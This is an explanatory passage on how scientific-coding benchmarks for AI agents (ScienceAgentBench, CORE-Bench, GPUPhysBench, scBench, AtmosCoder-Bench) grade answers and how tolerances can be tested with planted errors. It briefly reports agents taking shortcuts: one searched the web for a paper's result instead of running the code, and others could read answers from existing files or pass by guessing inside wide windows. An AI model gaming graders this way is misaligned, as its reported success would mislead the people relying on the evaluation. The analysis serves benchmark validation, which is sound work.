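The handwritten scripts rejected 33 (46%) of the 72 solutions that the generated scripts accepted. Moussa and colleagues say the accepted solutions reliably match those that the handwritten scripts would accept, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Overall agreement is high mostly because both scripts rejected many of the same solutions. The generated scripts may have been right to accept some of the 33, since a handwritten threshold can be wrong too, but whether a solution passes can depend heavily on who wrote the script.

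### Figures that a language model judges

For tasks that end in a figure, the grader sends the program's figure and a reference figure to GPT-4o for a quality score. The prompt comes from MatPlotAgent, earlier research on scientific plotting by language models. The grader averages the scores from three responses. In the developers' example, a map of gaps in Toronto's fire-station coverage passes if its average score is at least 60. Their description of the judge does not state the range of the scale.

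ScienceAgentBench cites earlier work showing that such a judge correlates "reasonably well with human raters" and acknowledges that the method is not perfect. A correlation with people's quality ratings doesn't show how often the judge misses a figure that looks good but plots the wrong quantity. Averaging three responses reduces random variation in the score, but it doesn't help if GPT-4o overlooks the same error each time.

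The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind the benchmark, publishes several reference programs on its project page. One task is to map how sinking land affects flooding and estimate the potential damage to buildings. The reference program calculates a damage cost for each building but does not plot it. Its figure shows flood depth in shades of blue, with the buildings outlined in red.

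A program that omitted the damage estimate, or made it a thousand times too large, could therefore draw the same map, and even a perfect judge would pass it. The reference program appears to match flood depths to buildings by row number instead of location, and the map doesn't show this either. On the other hand, a program that colored each building by its estimated damage would follow the instruction more fully, but its map would look less like the reference.

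The map's legend reads "Flood Depth" and gives no unit. The damage formula multiplies the depth by 0.01, which suggests that the depths are in centimetres. A correct map in metres would have the same colors, but its legend numbers would be a hundred times smaller. A map in centimetres whose depths were all too small by a factor of 100 would look identical to it, so a judge could not tell the two apart without a unit.

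In a task on brain recordings, the program must plot a 20-point moving average of the power in four frequency bands. A 10-point average would give similar curves with slightly more jitter, and GPT-4o might not notice the difference. These cases are also illustrations, and they suggest which errors a test of the judge should include.

The developers had two evaluators rate each of 102 programs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet against a list of required steps. The evaluators varied somewhat in how they judged the colors, scales and text labels of figures. Programs that had passed the automatic grader tended to get higher ratings, though the ratings of passing and failing programs overlapped. These results broadly support the success rate, but they can't be used to calculate the grader's error rate because the evaluators graded the code without seeing its output.

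Moussa and colleagues compared a judging model with a person, but on a different question. GPT-5.2 decided whether the reference outputs for D3-Gym were complete and plausible, and it agreed with one human annotator on 48 of 52 outputs. In all four disagreements, the model rejected an output that the person accepted. Their results imply that the person rejected 21 outputs and the model accepted none of them. With so few cases, the true rate at which the model accepts outputs the person would reject could still be as high as 14%. The model also didn't compare outputs with a reference figure, so the test is weak evidence about GPT-4o's verdicts in ScienceAgentBench.

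### Corrections to the benchmark

Tu and colleagues reported 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, all of which its developers confirmed. Seven were in the instructions, four were in the reference solutions, and one was in an evaluation script's search for drug names. One instruction named the wrong input file. In the Rondônia task, the reference program computed the wrong deforestation rate. An error like that can make the script reject the right percentage and accept the wrong one.

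Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models that Tu and colleagues tried. It found 10 of the 12 defects from the task materials alone and 11 when it also had an agent's program. But the list of 12 came from the same auditing process, so these results don't show how many defects remain.

Moussa and colleagues then released a corrected version, ScienceAgentBench-Verified. They revised nine instructions and updated the reference programs or results of three other tasks. Their list of changes includes none to the evaluation scripts. The instruction for the antiviral drug task now asks for names, which resolves the contradiction but leaves the lenient text search in place.

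The corrections changed scores only slightly:

| Agent | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-debug | 36 | 39 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 46 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 | 44 | 46 |

These gains would be expected if the defects had mainly caused false rejections. But revised instructions require new runs, whose results also vary by chance. In the 2024 experiments without expert notes, the standard deviation of the success rate across three runs of the same agent ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. One task is worth about one point, so some or all of the gains could be random.

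Tu and colleagues also cite a fall in the valid execution rate, from 43.1% to 41.2%, as a sign that the original version had given too much credit, but that rate doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. Among the average success rates that Moussa and colleagues report for small Qwen3 models, only one fell, from 8.5% to 8.2%, which is a difference of one program in 306 (three runs of 102 tasks).

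## CORE-Bench: reported values and prediction intervals

In CORE-Bench, the agent submits answers instead of a program. It receives the code and data behind a published paper, runs the code, and answers questions about the output in a file called `report.json`. The grader compares these answers with results that the benchmark's developers obtained by running the code themselves.

Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code, data and a working software environment together as a "capsule". They chose 90 capsules in Python or R from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, half for developing agents and half for testing them. For each capsule, they wrote one to eight questions about the output of a successful run, for a total of 181 questions. One question asks for a neural network's test accuracy after 10 epochs, or passes through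 the training data. Others ask for a correlation shown in a plot or the label on an axis.

### Three levels with the same questions

Each capsule appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | Instructions and a Dockerfile, which sets up the right software | Run the given command, then find the answers |
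| Hard | The code, the data and a README file | Install the software, work out the command, run it, then find the answers |

The questions are the same at every level, so a pass on Easy shows only that the agent found and read the right output. Princeton's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, covers the hardest level. The Inspect Evals suite runs CORE-Bench on Easy by default, so two CORE-Bench scores may come from very different tasks.

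A task counts as solved only if every answer is right, and at least one question per task has an answer that an agent can't guess, such as an open-ended number. In a task about trust in the police, for example, the agent must first say which of two samples, Antioquia or Colombia as a whole, had the lower homicide rate in 2000. A blind guess would be right half the time, but the agent must also report the p-value in a particular plot. When GPT-4o attempted this task on Easy, it opened the wrong figures, failed to find the p-value and wrote "> 0.05", so it failed the task whether or not its first answer was right.

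### Missing files, wrong keys and the first results

`report.json` stores each answer with the full text of its question as the key. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that Siegel and colleagues tested, sometimes failed to create the file or left out the correct keys. Either mistake fails the task, even if the agent ran the paper's code correctly.

The original grader counts an answer as wrong if the agent leaves out the full stop at the end of the question when it copies the question as the key. Because every answer in a task must be correct, one missing full stop can fail a task with eight correct answers. The Inspect Evals version removes trailing punctuation from keys and answers before comparing them.

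Siegel and colleagues addressed the problem by adapting AutoGPT into CORE-Agent, which has a programmatic check that the report exists and contains the right keys. They also prompted the agent to remove unnecessary text from its answers. The check covers only the format, so a wrong number under the right key still reaches the grader.

The first results, from 2024, show how much these changes and some other prompting hints helped:

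| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's score rose fivefold on Easy, where the agent doesn't have to run any code, so the gains must come from better reading and reporting. Siegel and colleagues don't separate the effect of the format check from that of the hints, which included advice on extracting text from PDFs, so we don't know what share of AutoGPT's failures were purely about format.

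Much of the remaining difficulty was in reading figures. On Easy, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 87.9% of text questions correctly but only 59.3% of questions about images. The agent was also inconsistent, solving 14 of the 45 test tasks at least once over three runs on Hard but only four every time. Agents have since become much better, and the top entry on Princeton's leaderboard reached 77.8% on Hard under automatic grading in 2025.

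### The prediction interval

Some programs give a slightly different result each time they run, for instance when a neural network starts from random weights. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran every capsule three times, and they accept a number if it lies inside a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated from past runs that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time.

The formula is based on how far a new run is likely to fall from the average of the old ones. Let x̄ be the mean of n manual runs, s their sample standard deviation, and x the result of a new, correct run. Suppose all the runs are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then x has variance σ² and x̄ has variance σ²/n, so the difference x − x̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

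The true σ is unknown, so s takes its place. The ratio

(x − x̄) / (s·√(1 + 1/n))

then follows Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for the uncertainty in s. It lies between −t(0.975, n − 1) and t(0.975, n − 1) in 95% of cases, which gives the acceptance window:

x̄ ± t(0.975, n − 1)·s·√(1 + 1/n)

For three runs, t(0.975, 2) is 4.303 and √(1 + 1/3) is 1.155. Their product is 4.97, so the prediction interval extends almost five sample standard deviations on each side of the mean.

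*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) prints code for CORE-Bench's method, and the code matches this formula. It divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. By default, NumPy's standard-deviation function divides by n, which would have made every three-run prediction interval 18% narrower.

If three runs have accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the mean is 0.82 and s is 0.01. The prediction interval's half-width is then 0.0497, so the grader accepts anything from about 0.770 to 0.870. That range is about ten percentage points wide, although the runs differ by at most two.

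Much of that width comes from the small number of runs. The table shows the windows for the same mean and standard deviation if the developers had made fewer or more runs:

| Manual runs | Half-width, in multiples of s | Window for a mean of 0.82 and s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.56 | 0.664 to 0.976 |
| 3 | 4.97 | 0.770 to 0.870 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 0.790 to 0.850 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.796 to 0.844 |

Running each capsule ten times instead of three would have halved the width of the prediction interval. Three runs was an understandable compromise, because Siegel and colleagues had 90 capsules to run, some of which take up to 45 minutes.

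With so few runs, the width also depends partly on chance, because three results can happen to fall close together or far apart, which changes s. If the normal assumption holds, the half-width is below 1.1σ for one question in twenty and above 8.6σ for another one in twenty. A window with a half-width of 1.1σ rejects about a quarter of correct runs, even if its center is exactly right. The 95% is therefore an average over all the windows three runs might have produced, and it doesn't apply to each question separately.

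False rejections of this kind can't affect the overall score much, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. At a 5% error rate, an agent that answered all 17 correctly would have an average of 0.85 of them marked wrong.

### Wrong runs inside a wide window

A wide window also lets in results from the wrong computation. Suppose the question asks for test accuracy after epoch 10 and the window is the one above, from 0.770 to 0.870. The values in this table are invented:

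| What the agent reports | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after epoch 7 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Accuracy on the validation data instead of the test data | 0.84 | Pass |
| Accuracy after leaving out a data-cleaning step | 0.78 | Pass |
| Accuracy of always predicting the largest class, which makes up 79% of the examples | 0.79 | Pass |
| Correct accuracy, given as a percentage | 82 | Fail |

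In the first four cases, the analysis is wrong but the number still passes. In the fourth, the model has learned nothing. The grader would reject the same mistakes if they moved the result by more than five points, so which mistakes it misses depends on how much each one changes the result on the particular dataset.

A wide prediction interval also weakens the protection that open-ended numerical answers give against guessing. An agent that knows roughly how accurate such models are could report an accuracy of 0.80 without running anything and pass. CORE-Agent is prompted to make its best guess when it is unsure what to do, so such guesses are plausible.

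Siegel and colleagues limited the problem by choosing capsules whose results vary little. They show the output of one they rejected, in which the probability of a spike was 0.423 in the first run and 0.783 in the second. Even if a third run had landed halfway between the two, the prediction interval would have stretched from −0.29 to 1.50 and accepted every possible probability. However, their selection rule has no numerical cut-off, so it sets no maximum width for the 17 remaining intervals.

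### Windows of zero width

For most numerical questions, the three manual runs gave the same value. The standard deviation is then zero, so the prediction interval's half-width is 4.97 × 0 = 0 and only that exact value passes. If all three runs gave 0.82, for example, an answer of 0.8200001 fails.

This strictness is good at excluding wrong analyses. One capsule computes four versions of the area under a curve for a set of drug-response data. In several runs that Nadgir and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4 reported the wrong one and failed. They traced the causes of 56 failed attempts on an updated set of CORE-Bench tasks, and the most common was a wrong metric or computation (18 cases). This sample includes only errors that the grader caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many the grader missed.

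The same capsule shows that a zero-width window can reject a correct answer. The program prints the correct area as 0.4929241 in the plot's title and as 0.493 in the legend, and the window accepts only the value the developers stored. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's December 2025 announcement, mentions tiny floating-point differences as another cause of false rejections. Manual regrading raised the top agent's score from 78% to 95%.

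Zero width would be reasonable if three identical runs proved that a correct result can never change, but Nadgir and colleagues found several cases where it did:

- **Chance.** One question asks which line in a plot is highest at iteration 10. Three runs gave the same label, but agents kept failing without any apparent mistake. The team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varies.
- **A fixed random seed.** The p-value in the police task comes from random resampling. The script sets the seed, the number that determines the random draws, at the very beginning. A full run therefore repeats exactly, but an agent that runs only the resampling step gets different draws and a different p-value.
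- **Software versions.** One question asks for a value on a curve that measures a classifier's performance. The value under Python 3.12 and newer libraries differs from the one under the paper's original Python 3.6.

Three runs are too few to rule out the first kind of variation. A program that gave a different answer 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of giving the usual answer three times in a row. More runs would help with that but not with the other two cases, because repeating the full run in the same environment can't show what happens in a partial run or a different environment. On Hard, the agent has to build its own environment, so software differences are likely.

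CORE-Bench v1.1, the updated benchmark, widens the interval slightly. Nadgir and colleagues extended each end by the default tolerance of NumPy's `isclose`, which applies the same rule as `allclose` to individual numbers. For an area of 0.4929241, this allows a difference of about 0.000005, which is enough for floating-point noise but not for the rounded value 0.493, which differs by 0.000076. They therefore also accept unrounded answers where the reference value is rounded, and for this question they list both forms as correct.

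Since December 2025, the Inspect Evals version has rounded the agent's answer to the precision of the reference value. This also solves the problem of extra digits, but it makes the accepted range depend on how many decimals the developers stored. With a reference value of 0.493, answers from about 0.4925 to 0.4935 pass. With a reference value of 0.8, answers from about 0.75 to 0.85 pass, a range as wide as the one for the noisy neural network, even though the result may not vary at all.

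### Where the number came from

The grader can't determine how the agent got its number. This hardly matters on Easy, where the task is to read an existing file, but it matters more on Hard, where the agent is supposed to run the paper's code.

Nadgir and colleagues found that in 20 of the 45 Hard test tasks, an agent could read the answer from a file already in the capsule or get it with a trivial operation. One question asks how many arguments about methods people made to defend original studies that replications had contradicted. An agent could answer it by counting the rows marked TRUE in one column of a data file. Another asks for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default color order. The team removed or changed the affected tasks in v1.1.

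Agents can also find answers on the internet. In one v1.1 run, broken links left GPT-5.4's data folder empty. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a value it found there. It failed because the value was for a different experimental condition. If it had picked the right number from the paper, and the code reproduces that number, it would have passed without running the analysis.

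Agents can also replace the paper's code with their own. In v1.1 runs, agents passed 67.8% of the 59 attempts in which they rewrote the program from scratch, compared with 95.2% of the 269 in which they repaired the original. Getting the same number from independent code is some evidence that the number is right, but it doesn't show that the paper's own code runs, which is what someone checking reproducibility wants to know.

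### Whether the paper is right

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the output of a paper's code. Siegel and colleagues state that they did not aim to check whether the papers' reported results are correct, so they saw no need to include papers whose code fails to reproduce.

As with SciCode's reference solutions, a mistake in the code carries over into the reference value. Suppose a program accidentally trains its model on some of the test data and prints an accuracy of 0.95. The developers run it three times and store 0.95. An agent then passes if it runs the program unchanged, but fails if it notices the leak, fixes it and reports 0.88. That is the right result for a test of reproduction, even though fixing the leak is better science.

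A mistake in the stored answer has a similar effect. In one task that Nadgir and colleagues corrected, the question asked for the highest value on a y-axis, but the developers had stored the lowest.

In a separate experiment, Nadgir and colleagues compared reproduced results with published ones. Five researchers, working with and without an AI agent, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers. If the first run did not match the published value, they ran the code twice more and checked whether the value lay inside the prediction interval of the three runs. At least one attempt matched for 18 of the papers. This test can detect a mismatch between a paper and its code, but it misses faults in the code that produced the published number. The test is also easier to pass when results are noisy, because three scattered runs produce an interval wide enough to include almost any published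 value.

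## Testing tolerances with planted errors and known-correct variants

CORE-Bench computes its prediction interval from correct runs alone, so the interval reflects how much the right answer varies but not how close a wrong analysis might come to it. Developers have better evidence for a tolerance if they measure both. They can do this by grading several programs they know to be correct, then grading copies with one planted error each, and setting the tolerance between the two groups of results.

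Suppose the correct programs differ from the reference value by at most c, and the broken ones by at least w. If c is smaller than w, any tolerance ε between them accepts every correct program tested and rejects every broken one. The safety factor is ε/c for the correct programs and w/ε for the broken ones, and the two are equal when ε = √(c·w). For example, if c = 10⁻⁵ and w = 10⁻³, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ makes both safety factors ten.

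If c is larger than w, no tolerance separates the groups. The developers have to compute a more accurate reference value, choose inputs on which the mistake has a larger effect, or ask a narrower question. They can use correct variants to detect a tolerance that is too tight, a fault that Hu and colleagues found in some SciCode tests, but they need planted errors to detect one that is too loose.

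### How GPUPhysBench measures error

Sun, He and colleagues (2026) tested tolerances with both planted errors and known-correct variants in *GPUPhysBench*, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent writes fast simulation code for a graphics processor. The tasks cover fluids, deformable solids and granular materials, and range from single operations to complete simulation steps. The prompt specifies the equations, the numerical method, the boundary conditions and, where relevant, when an iterative solver should stop.

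The grader runs each submission on a public set of inputs, which the agent can inspect, and on a hidden set. The hidden inputs are almost the same size but use different random seeds or starting conditions, and in 16 tasks they also use a different geometry, such as different obstacle positions. The agent never sees the reference outputs for either set.

In 45 tasks, the grader compares the submission's output g with the output r of a reference program. Most of these checks use the relative ℓ2 error:

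‖g − r‖₂ / ‖r‖₂

Here ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Where possible, the grader applies this formula to the change produced by the simulation step. Suppose every particle starts near position 1,000 and should move by 0.01. A program that moves nothing has a relative error of only 10⁻⁵ in the positions, but 100% in the displacements.

The formula pools all the values, so it can hide a large error in a few of them. One cloth task has about 1.05 million particles and a tolerance of 4 × 10⁻³ on their displacements. If all the particles should move equally far, a program that failed to move 16 of them at all would still pass. NumPy's `allclose` would be stricter because it checks every element separately.

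The tolerances vary widely between tasks. A task that only moves values from one grid cell to the next has a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, while one that detects collisions between vertices has a tolerance of 3 × 10⁻². A single tolerance for the whole benchmark would be far too loose for some tasks or too tight for others.

The other five tasks use solvers, and the grader checks whether their answers satisfy the equations. To solve A x = b, for example, the program must return an x for which ‖b − A x‖₂ / ‖b‖₂ is below 10⁻⁶. This check needs no stored solution, so an error in a reference solution can't affect it. The grader recomputes the residual, b − A x, from the returned x because rounding errors can make a solver's own running estimate drift from the true value.

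A small residual doesn't always identify a single solution. In one task, adding a constant to every active value of x gives another solution, so equally valid programs could return different numbers. The grader therefore also requires those values to average zero.

### How far correct programs differ

To put all tasks on one scale, Sun and colleagues divide each error by its tolerance and take the largest ratio across all of a task's checks and both input sets. A ratio below 1 passes.

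The known-correct variants are the reference programs compiled with one setting changed. Graphics processors can compute a × b + c in one operation that rounds once. The changed setting turns this feature off, so the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, which slightly alters nearly every calculation. All 45 variants in the comparison tasks passed, with a median ratio of 0.012 and a maximum of 0.18.

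This is a mild test because it changes the rounding and leaves the algorithm alone. Agents write their own algorithms, and their programs differed more:

| Programs in the comparison tasks | Number | Median ratio | Ratio closest to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| References with different rounding | 45 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Agents' submissions that passed | 234 | 0.027 | 0.60 |
| Agents' submissions that failed | 27 | above 100 | 2.2 |

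If Sun and colleagues had used only the first row to set the tolerances, they might have cut them to a quarter of their size and rejected correct programs.

The second row contains every submission that passed, including any wrong program that the grader missed. Sun and colleagues inspected the three passing submissions with the largest ratios and found them correct. This is a reasonable way to check whether the tolerances are too tight, but it could miss a subtly wrong program with a ratio of 0.05. The two strongest agents passed all 50 tasks, so the grader can't detect any mistakes left in their programs.

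Two of the three inspected submissions, with ratios of 0.56 and 0.60, came from a fluid task that requires solving for the pressure twice. Most of the error came from the reference program, whose pressure solver stops at a relative residual of 10⁻⁴, as the task specifies. Against a reference solved to 10⁻⁶, the same submissions had ratios of 0.18 and 0.29. Every submission to this task had a ratio of at least 0.53, so the imprecision of the reference took up about half the tolerance. This leaves a correct program a safety factor of only about 1.7, the smallest for correct programs. Sun and colleagues note that a more tightly solved reference would increase it.

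The third submission calculates when the edges of moving cloth collide. All but one of its results matched the reference to within the last digit. The exception involved an edge that crosses another about 10⁻⁶ from its end. Rounding made the submission miss that crossing and report the edge's next collision instead, which raised the ratio to 0.57. Because the ℓ2 norm adds squared errors, four misses of the same size would double the ratio to 1.14 and fail a correct program. A small tolerance is therefore risky when rounding can change a yes-or-no decision inside the program.

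### How far planted errors differ

For the other half of the experiment, Sun and colleagues chose nine tasks and made four broken copies of each reference program. Each copy contains one small edit that a programmer could plausibly make by mistake. The edits fall into five classes:

- leaving out a term
- reversing a sign
- mishandling a boundary
- using values from the wrong stage of the calculation, or overwriting them too early
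- using a wrong coefficient or stopping rule

The grader rejected all 36 copies. Their median ratio was about 1,600, and 26 of them exceeded the tolerance by more than a factor of 100. Four came within a factor of ten:

| Task | Planted error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid step with two pressure solves | The solver stops at a residual of 10⁻² instead of 10⁻⁴ | 1.07 on public inputs, 3.4 on hidden inputs |
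| Fluid step with particles | Gravity has the wrong sign | 1.7 |
| Collisions between edges | The search for the moment of contact stops after 15 steps instead of 30 | 6.0 |
| Cloth step | The program overwrites positions while it still needs the old ones | 8.7 |

No planted error passed, but the hidden inputs widened the margin by which the badly solved pressure failed. On the public inputs alone, it would have passed if the tolerance had been just 8% larger.

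The grader only narrowly catches the gravity error, even though the error makes water fall upward. This is because it checks a single time step, in which gravity changes the velocities much less than pressure does. The error is only about 1.4%, or 1.7 times the task's 0.8% tolerance. Over many steps, the mistake would ruin the simulation.

Omitting gravity altogether would probably pass. Reversing gravity changes its contribution from +1 to −1, while omitting it changes the contribution from +1 to 0, which is half as large an error. If the output responds roughly in proportion, the ratio would be about 0.85. None of the 36 planted errors had a ratio below 1, so omitting gravity was presumably not among them.

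Halving the tolerance for this task should catch the omission without rejecting good programs. When Sun and colleagues repaired one agent's faulty submission to the same task, its ratio fell to 0.16, similar to the ratios of submissions that had passed. Halving the tolerance would raise that ratio to 0.32, and the ratio for the program without gravity to about 1.7.

Sun and colleagues conclude that moderately different thresholds would not change any outcome. This holds for the agents' submissions to the comparison tasks in the main experiment, at any tolerance between 0.6 and 2.2 times the chosen one, but not for the solver tasks, where programs stop once they meet the required residual. Passing submissions to the solver tasks had a median ratio of error to tolerance of 0.73, so regrading them at 0.6 times the tolerance would reject at least half. Doubling the tolerances would also have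 let the planted reversed-gravity error pass. In a repeat run, GPT-5.6-Sol submitted a cloth-collision program with a ratio of 0.88 on the public inputs and 1.38 on the hidden ones. It would have passed with a tolerance 40% larger, so the gap between passing and failing programs is narrower than it appeared in the main runs.

Planted errors of this kind can't reveal a mistake in the reference program. The broken copies and the copies with different rounding all contain the same mistake, so it cancels out of every comparison. Sun and colleagues therefore checked the references separately against simpler serial programs and ran complete simulations. In one, fluid flows past a cylinder and sheds a regular trail of vortices. The simulated Strouhal number, which describes how often the vortices form, was 0.197, close to the experimental value of about 0.2.

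### Windows that cover several valid analyses

GPUPhysBench can use tight tolerances because its prompts prescribe the method. Biologists often have several defensible ways to analyze the same data, and these can give noticeably different numbers.

Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *SpatialBench*, which has 146 tasks on spatial transcriptomics, the measurement of gene activity at different places in a tissue. They ran several independent baselines on each problem and inspected the failures by hand to separate grader bugs from real mistakes. This can reveal correct answers that the grader rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. They did check for lucky guesses, and as with scBench, they removed problems that agents could solve without analyzing the data.

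The same team's later benchmark, scBench, sets wider tolerances when the agent has more freedom. Workman and colleagues use the widest tolerances when the prompt gives only a biological goal, such as filtering out low-quality cells. If the prompt names a method and leaves only its parameters open, the tolerance can be tighter. When the original paper doesn't report a parameter, they use a standard default and widen the tolerance to allow for other choices.

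One scBench item uses nerve cells from dorsal root ganglia, clusters of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord. The agent must group the cells with the Leiden algorithm and report the number of groups. The reference value is 16 and the tolerance is 3, so any whole number from 13 to 19 passes. Some tolerance is necessary because the algorithm is partly random and the number of groups depends on a resolution setting. Requiring an exact match would mostly test whether the agent picked the developers' setting.

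But an analysis with a serious fault could also produce 13 to 19 groups. An agent might forget to normalize the data, so that cells group partly by how many molecules the instrument captured from them. It might keep droplets that contain two cells, or fail to correct for differences between batches. To check whether the window rejects such analyses, the developers could run each one and count how many give a number from 13 to 19. If most do, narrowing the window will not help much, since valid analyses are spread over the same range. The task would need to ask for something else, such as which cells belong together.

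Another item asks how much the variation within cell clusters changed after a lung cancer model received the drug cisplatin. The agent reports the ratio of variation after treatment to variation before it, and any ratio of at least 1.0 passes. An answer of 1, meaning no change, and an answer of 50 would therefore both pass. A planted error that skipped the comparison and always returned 1 would have exposed the problem.

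The choice of measure can also weaken a check. SpatialBench graded three problems by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of proportions align when treated as vectors. The scBench blood-cell item described earlier has reference shares of 59.0%, 20.3%, 5.0%, 14.8% and 0.7%. An answer that sets the 5.0% and 0.7% categories to zero and gets the others right has a cosine similarity of 0.997 out of 1. Deleting a rare cell type is therefore an obvious error to plant when testing such a measure.

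SpatialBench's tolerance windows may be catching one real mistake that models made, which was setting a gene cutoff that discards too many cells. In some of its assays, each cell yields few detectable genes, so a reasonable minimum is between 5 and 20. Claude Opus 4.5 typically used a cutoff of 10, but most other models used 200, a common choice for ordinary single-cell data. Opus 4.5 passed 21.7% of the quality-control tasks and GPT-5.2 passed 10.0%. This is weak evidence because the models differ in other ways and there are only 20 such tasks, but it would be easy to test each window on the answer that a cutoff of 200 produces.

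### Grading the same answers with different tolerances

A cheaper check is to keep the answers and change the tolerance. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, did this for several models. Their benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, contains 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. The model writes a function, the grader runs it, and each returned number a passes if it is within 5% of any accepted value e:

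min |a − e| / |e| ≤ 0.05

The minimum is over all the accepted values for that quantity. Some quantities have several because textbooks use different conventions, such as whether a downward flux is positive or negative. Accepting all of them prevents false rejections, but if the list contains both a number and its negative, the grader can't detect a sign error. Every quantity in a problem must pass, and some problems have as many as fourteen quantities.

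The grader converts the numbers to common units before comparing them, so a pressure in hectopascals can match a reference in pascals. Temperatures are harder because the Kelvin and Celsius scales have different zeros, which makes a percentage tolerance depend on the scale. A 5% tolerance is 14.5 degrees at 290 K but less than one degree at the equivalent 17 °C.

A relative tolerance could hide a basic mistake in meteorology. Dry air cools by about 10 degrees when it rises a kilometre, while saturated air might cool by about 5. Starting at 290 K, the results are 280 K and 285 K, which differ by less than 2%. In Celsius, they are about 7 °C and 12 °C, a difference of about 70%. A grader that applied a 2% tolerance in kelvins would accept an answer calculated for the wrong process.

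Ran and colleagues tested the effect of the tolerance on 670 questions from another benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but the models had to compute the answers without seeing the options. The table gives the percentage correct at each tolerance:

| Model | 5% | 10% | 20% | Gain from 5% to 20%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 |
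| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 53.0 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3 | 20.0 | 21.9 | 2.6 |

The scores change little with the tolerance, and the models stay in the same order. Only 3% to 7% of the answers that fail at a 5% tolerance would pass at 20%, so most rejected answers are far from the reference value. Faults in the answer key matter more. An audit flagged 19 of the 67 question templates as defective, and leaving those out raised the models' scores by 6 to 18 points.

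Stable scores do not show that answers within 5% of the reference are right, because the test does not check answers inside that range. We can roughly estimate the rate of false acceptances if we assume that wrong answers are about as common from 0% to 5% away from the reference as from 5% to 10% away. Widening the tolerance from 5% to 10% raises scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points, so about one answer in a hundred might be a false acceptance. The true rate could be higher if common mistakes, such as using the wrong cooling rate, change the result only slightly, or lower if many answers in the 5% to 10% band are correct apart from rounding.

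### Wrong methods that models choose themselves

Ran and colleagues also built 67 trap problems, which are similar to planted errors. Each changes one detail of an existing problem so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. For example, a familiar approximation might no longer hold, or the curvature of the Earth might matter. The developers wrote a program for each wrong method and stored its output alongside the correct answer, so they could recognize when a model had used that method.

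Models made the predicted mistakes. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned the wrong values the developers had calculated in advance. Some of the traps came from problems on which several strong models had already given the same wrong answer, so these errors are more realistic than ones a tester invents.

However, the traps can't be used to measure how often the 5% tolerance lets a wrong method pass, because Ran and colleagues kept a trap only if its wrong answer was well outside the tolerance. The wrong answers differed from the correct ones by 13% to 880%, with a median of 65%. This selection makes sense for testing models, since a trap is useless if the grader accepts the wrong answer. The discarded candidates would be the most interesting ones for testing the grader, because they include any wrong methods whose answers fall within the tolerance.

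A 20% tolerance would raise most models' scores by only two or three points, but it would accept the wrong method that comes closest to the correct answer, which is 13% off.

### Testing the rules that match answers

Graders that extract an answer from text need a similar test of their matching rules. If the reference answer is the gene TP53, a planted error might be "not TP53". A rule that only searches for the gene's name would accept it, just as ScienceAgentBench's script accepts any line containing "Foscarnet". Known-correct variants would include the gene's name in lower case or followed by a full stop.

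*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) examined how much such rules affected a real result. It compared agents with and without long, profession-specific instructions on 60 bioinformatics problems from Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, with three runs of each problem. Kassis wrote the grading rules from the benchmark's rubrics. Numerical answers in a separate set of text-only tasks had a tolerance of 1%, with an absolute minimum of 10⁻⁹.

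Stricter parsing rules did not change any score on the bioinformatics problems. Agents with the long instructions solved 9.4 percentage points fewer problems than the others before Kassis fixed two bugs in the answer keys and parser, and 10.0 points fewer afterwards. With 180 runs on each side, the difference between these gaps is a net change of one run, although several changes in opposite directions could have produced it.

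The unchanged results show that these agents gave no answers that the normal rules accepted and the stricter ones rejected. Both sets of rules could still accept an answer they should reject, such as a lucky guess or a correct gene name from a faulty analysis. Kassis acknowledges that the rules may accept guesses and reject valid paraphrases.

### Whether planted errors resemble agents' errors

A miss rate measured with planted errors covers only the errors the testers thought of. Agents may make other errors, and they may make some errors very often. Suppose a grader catches 35 of 36 planted errors, a miss rate of about 3%. If agents make the remaining error in half of their wrong answers, the grader misses at least half of all their wrong answers.

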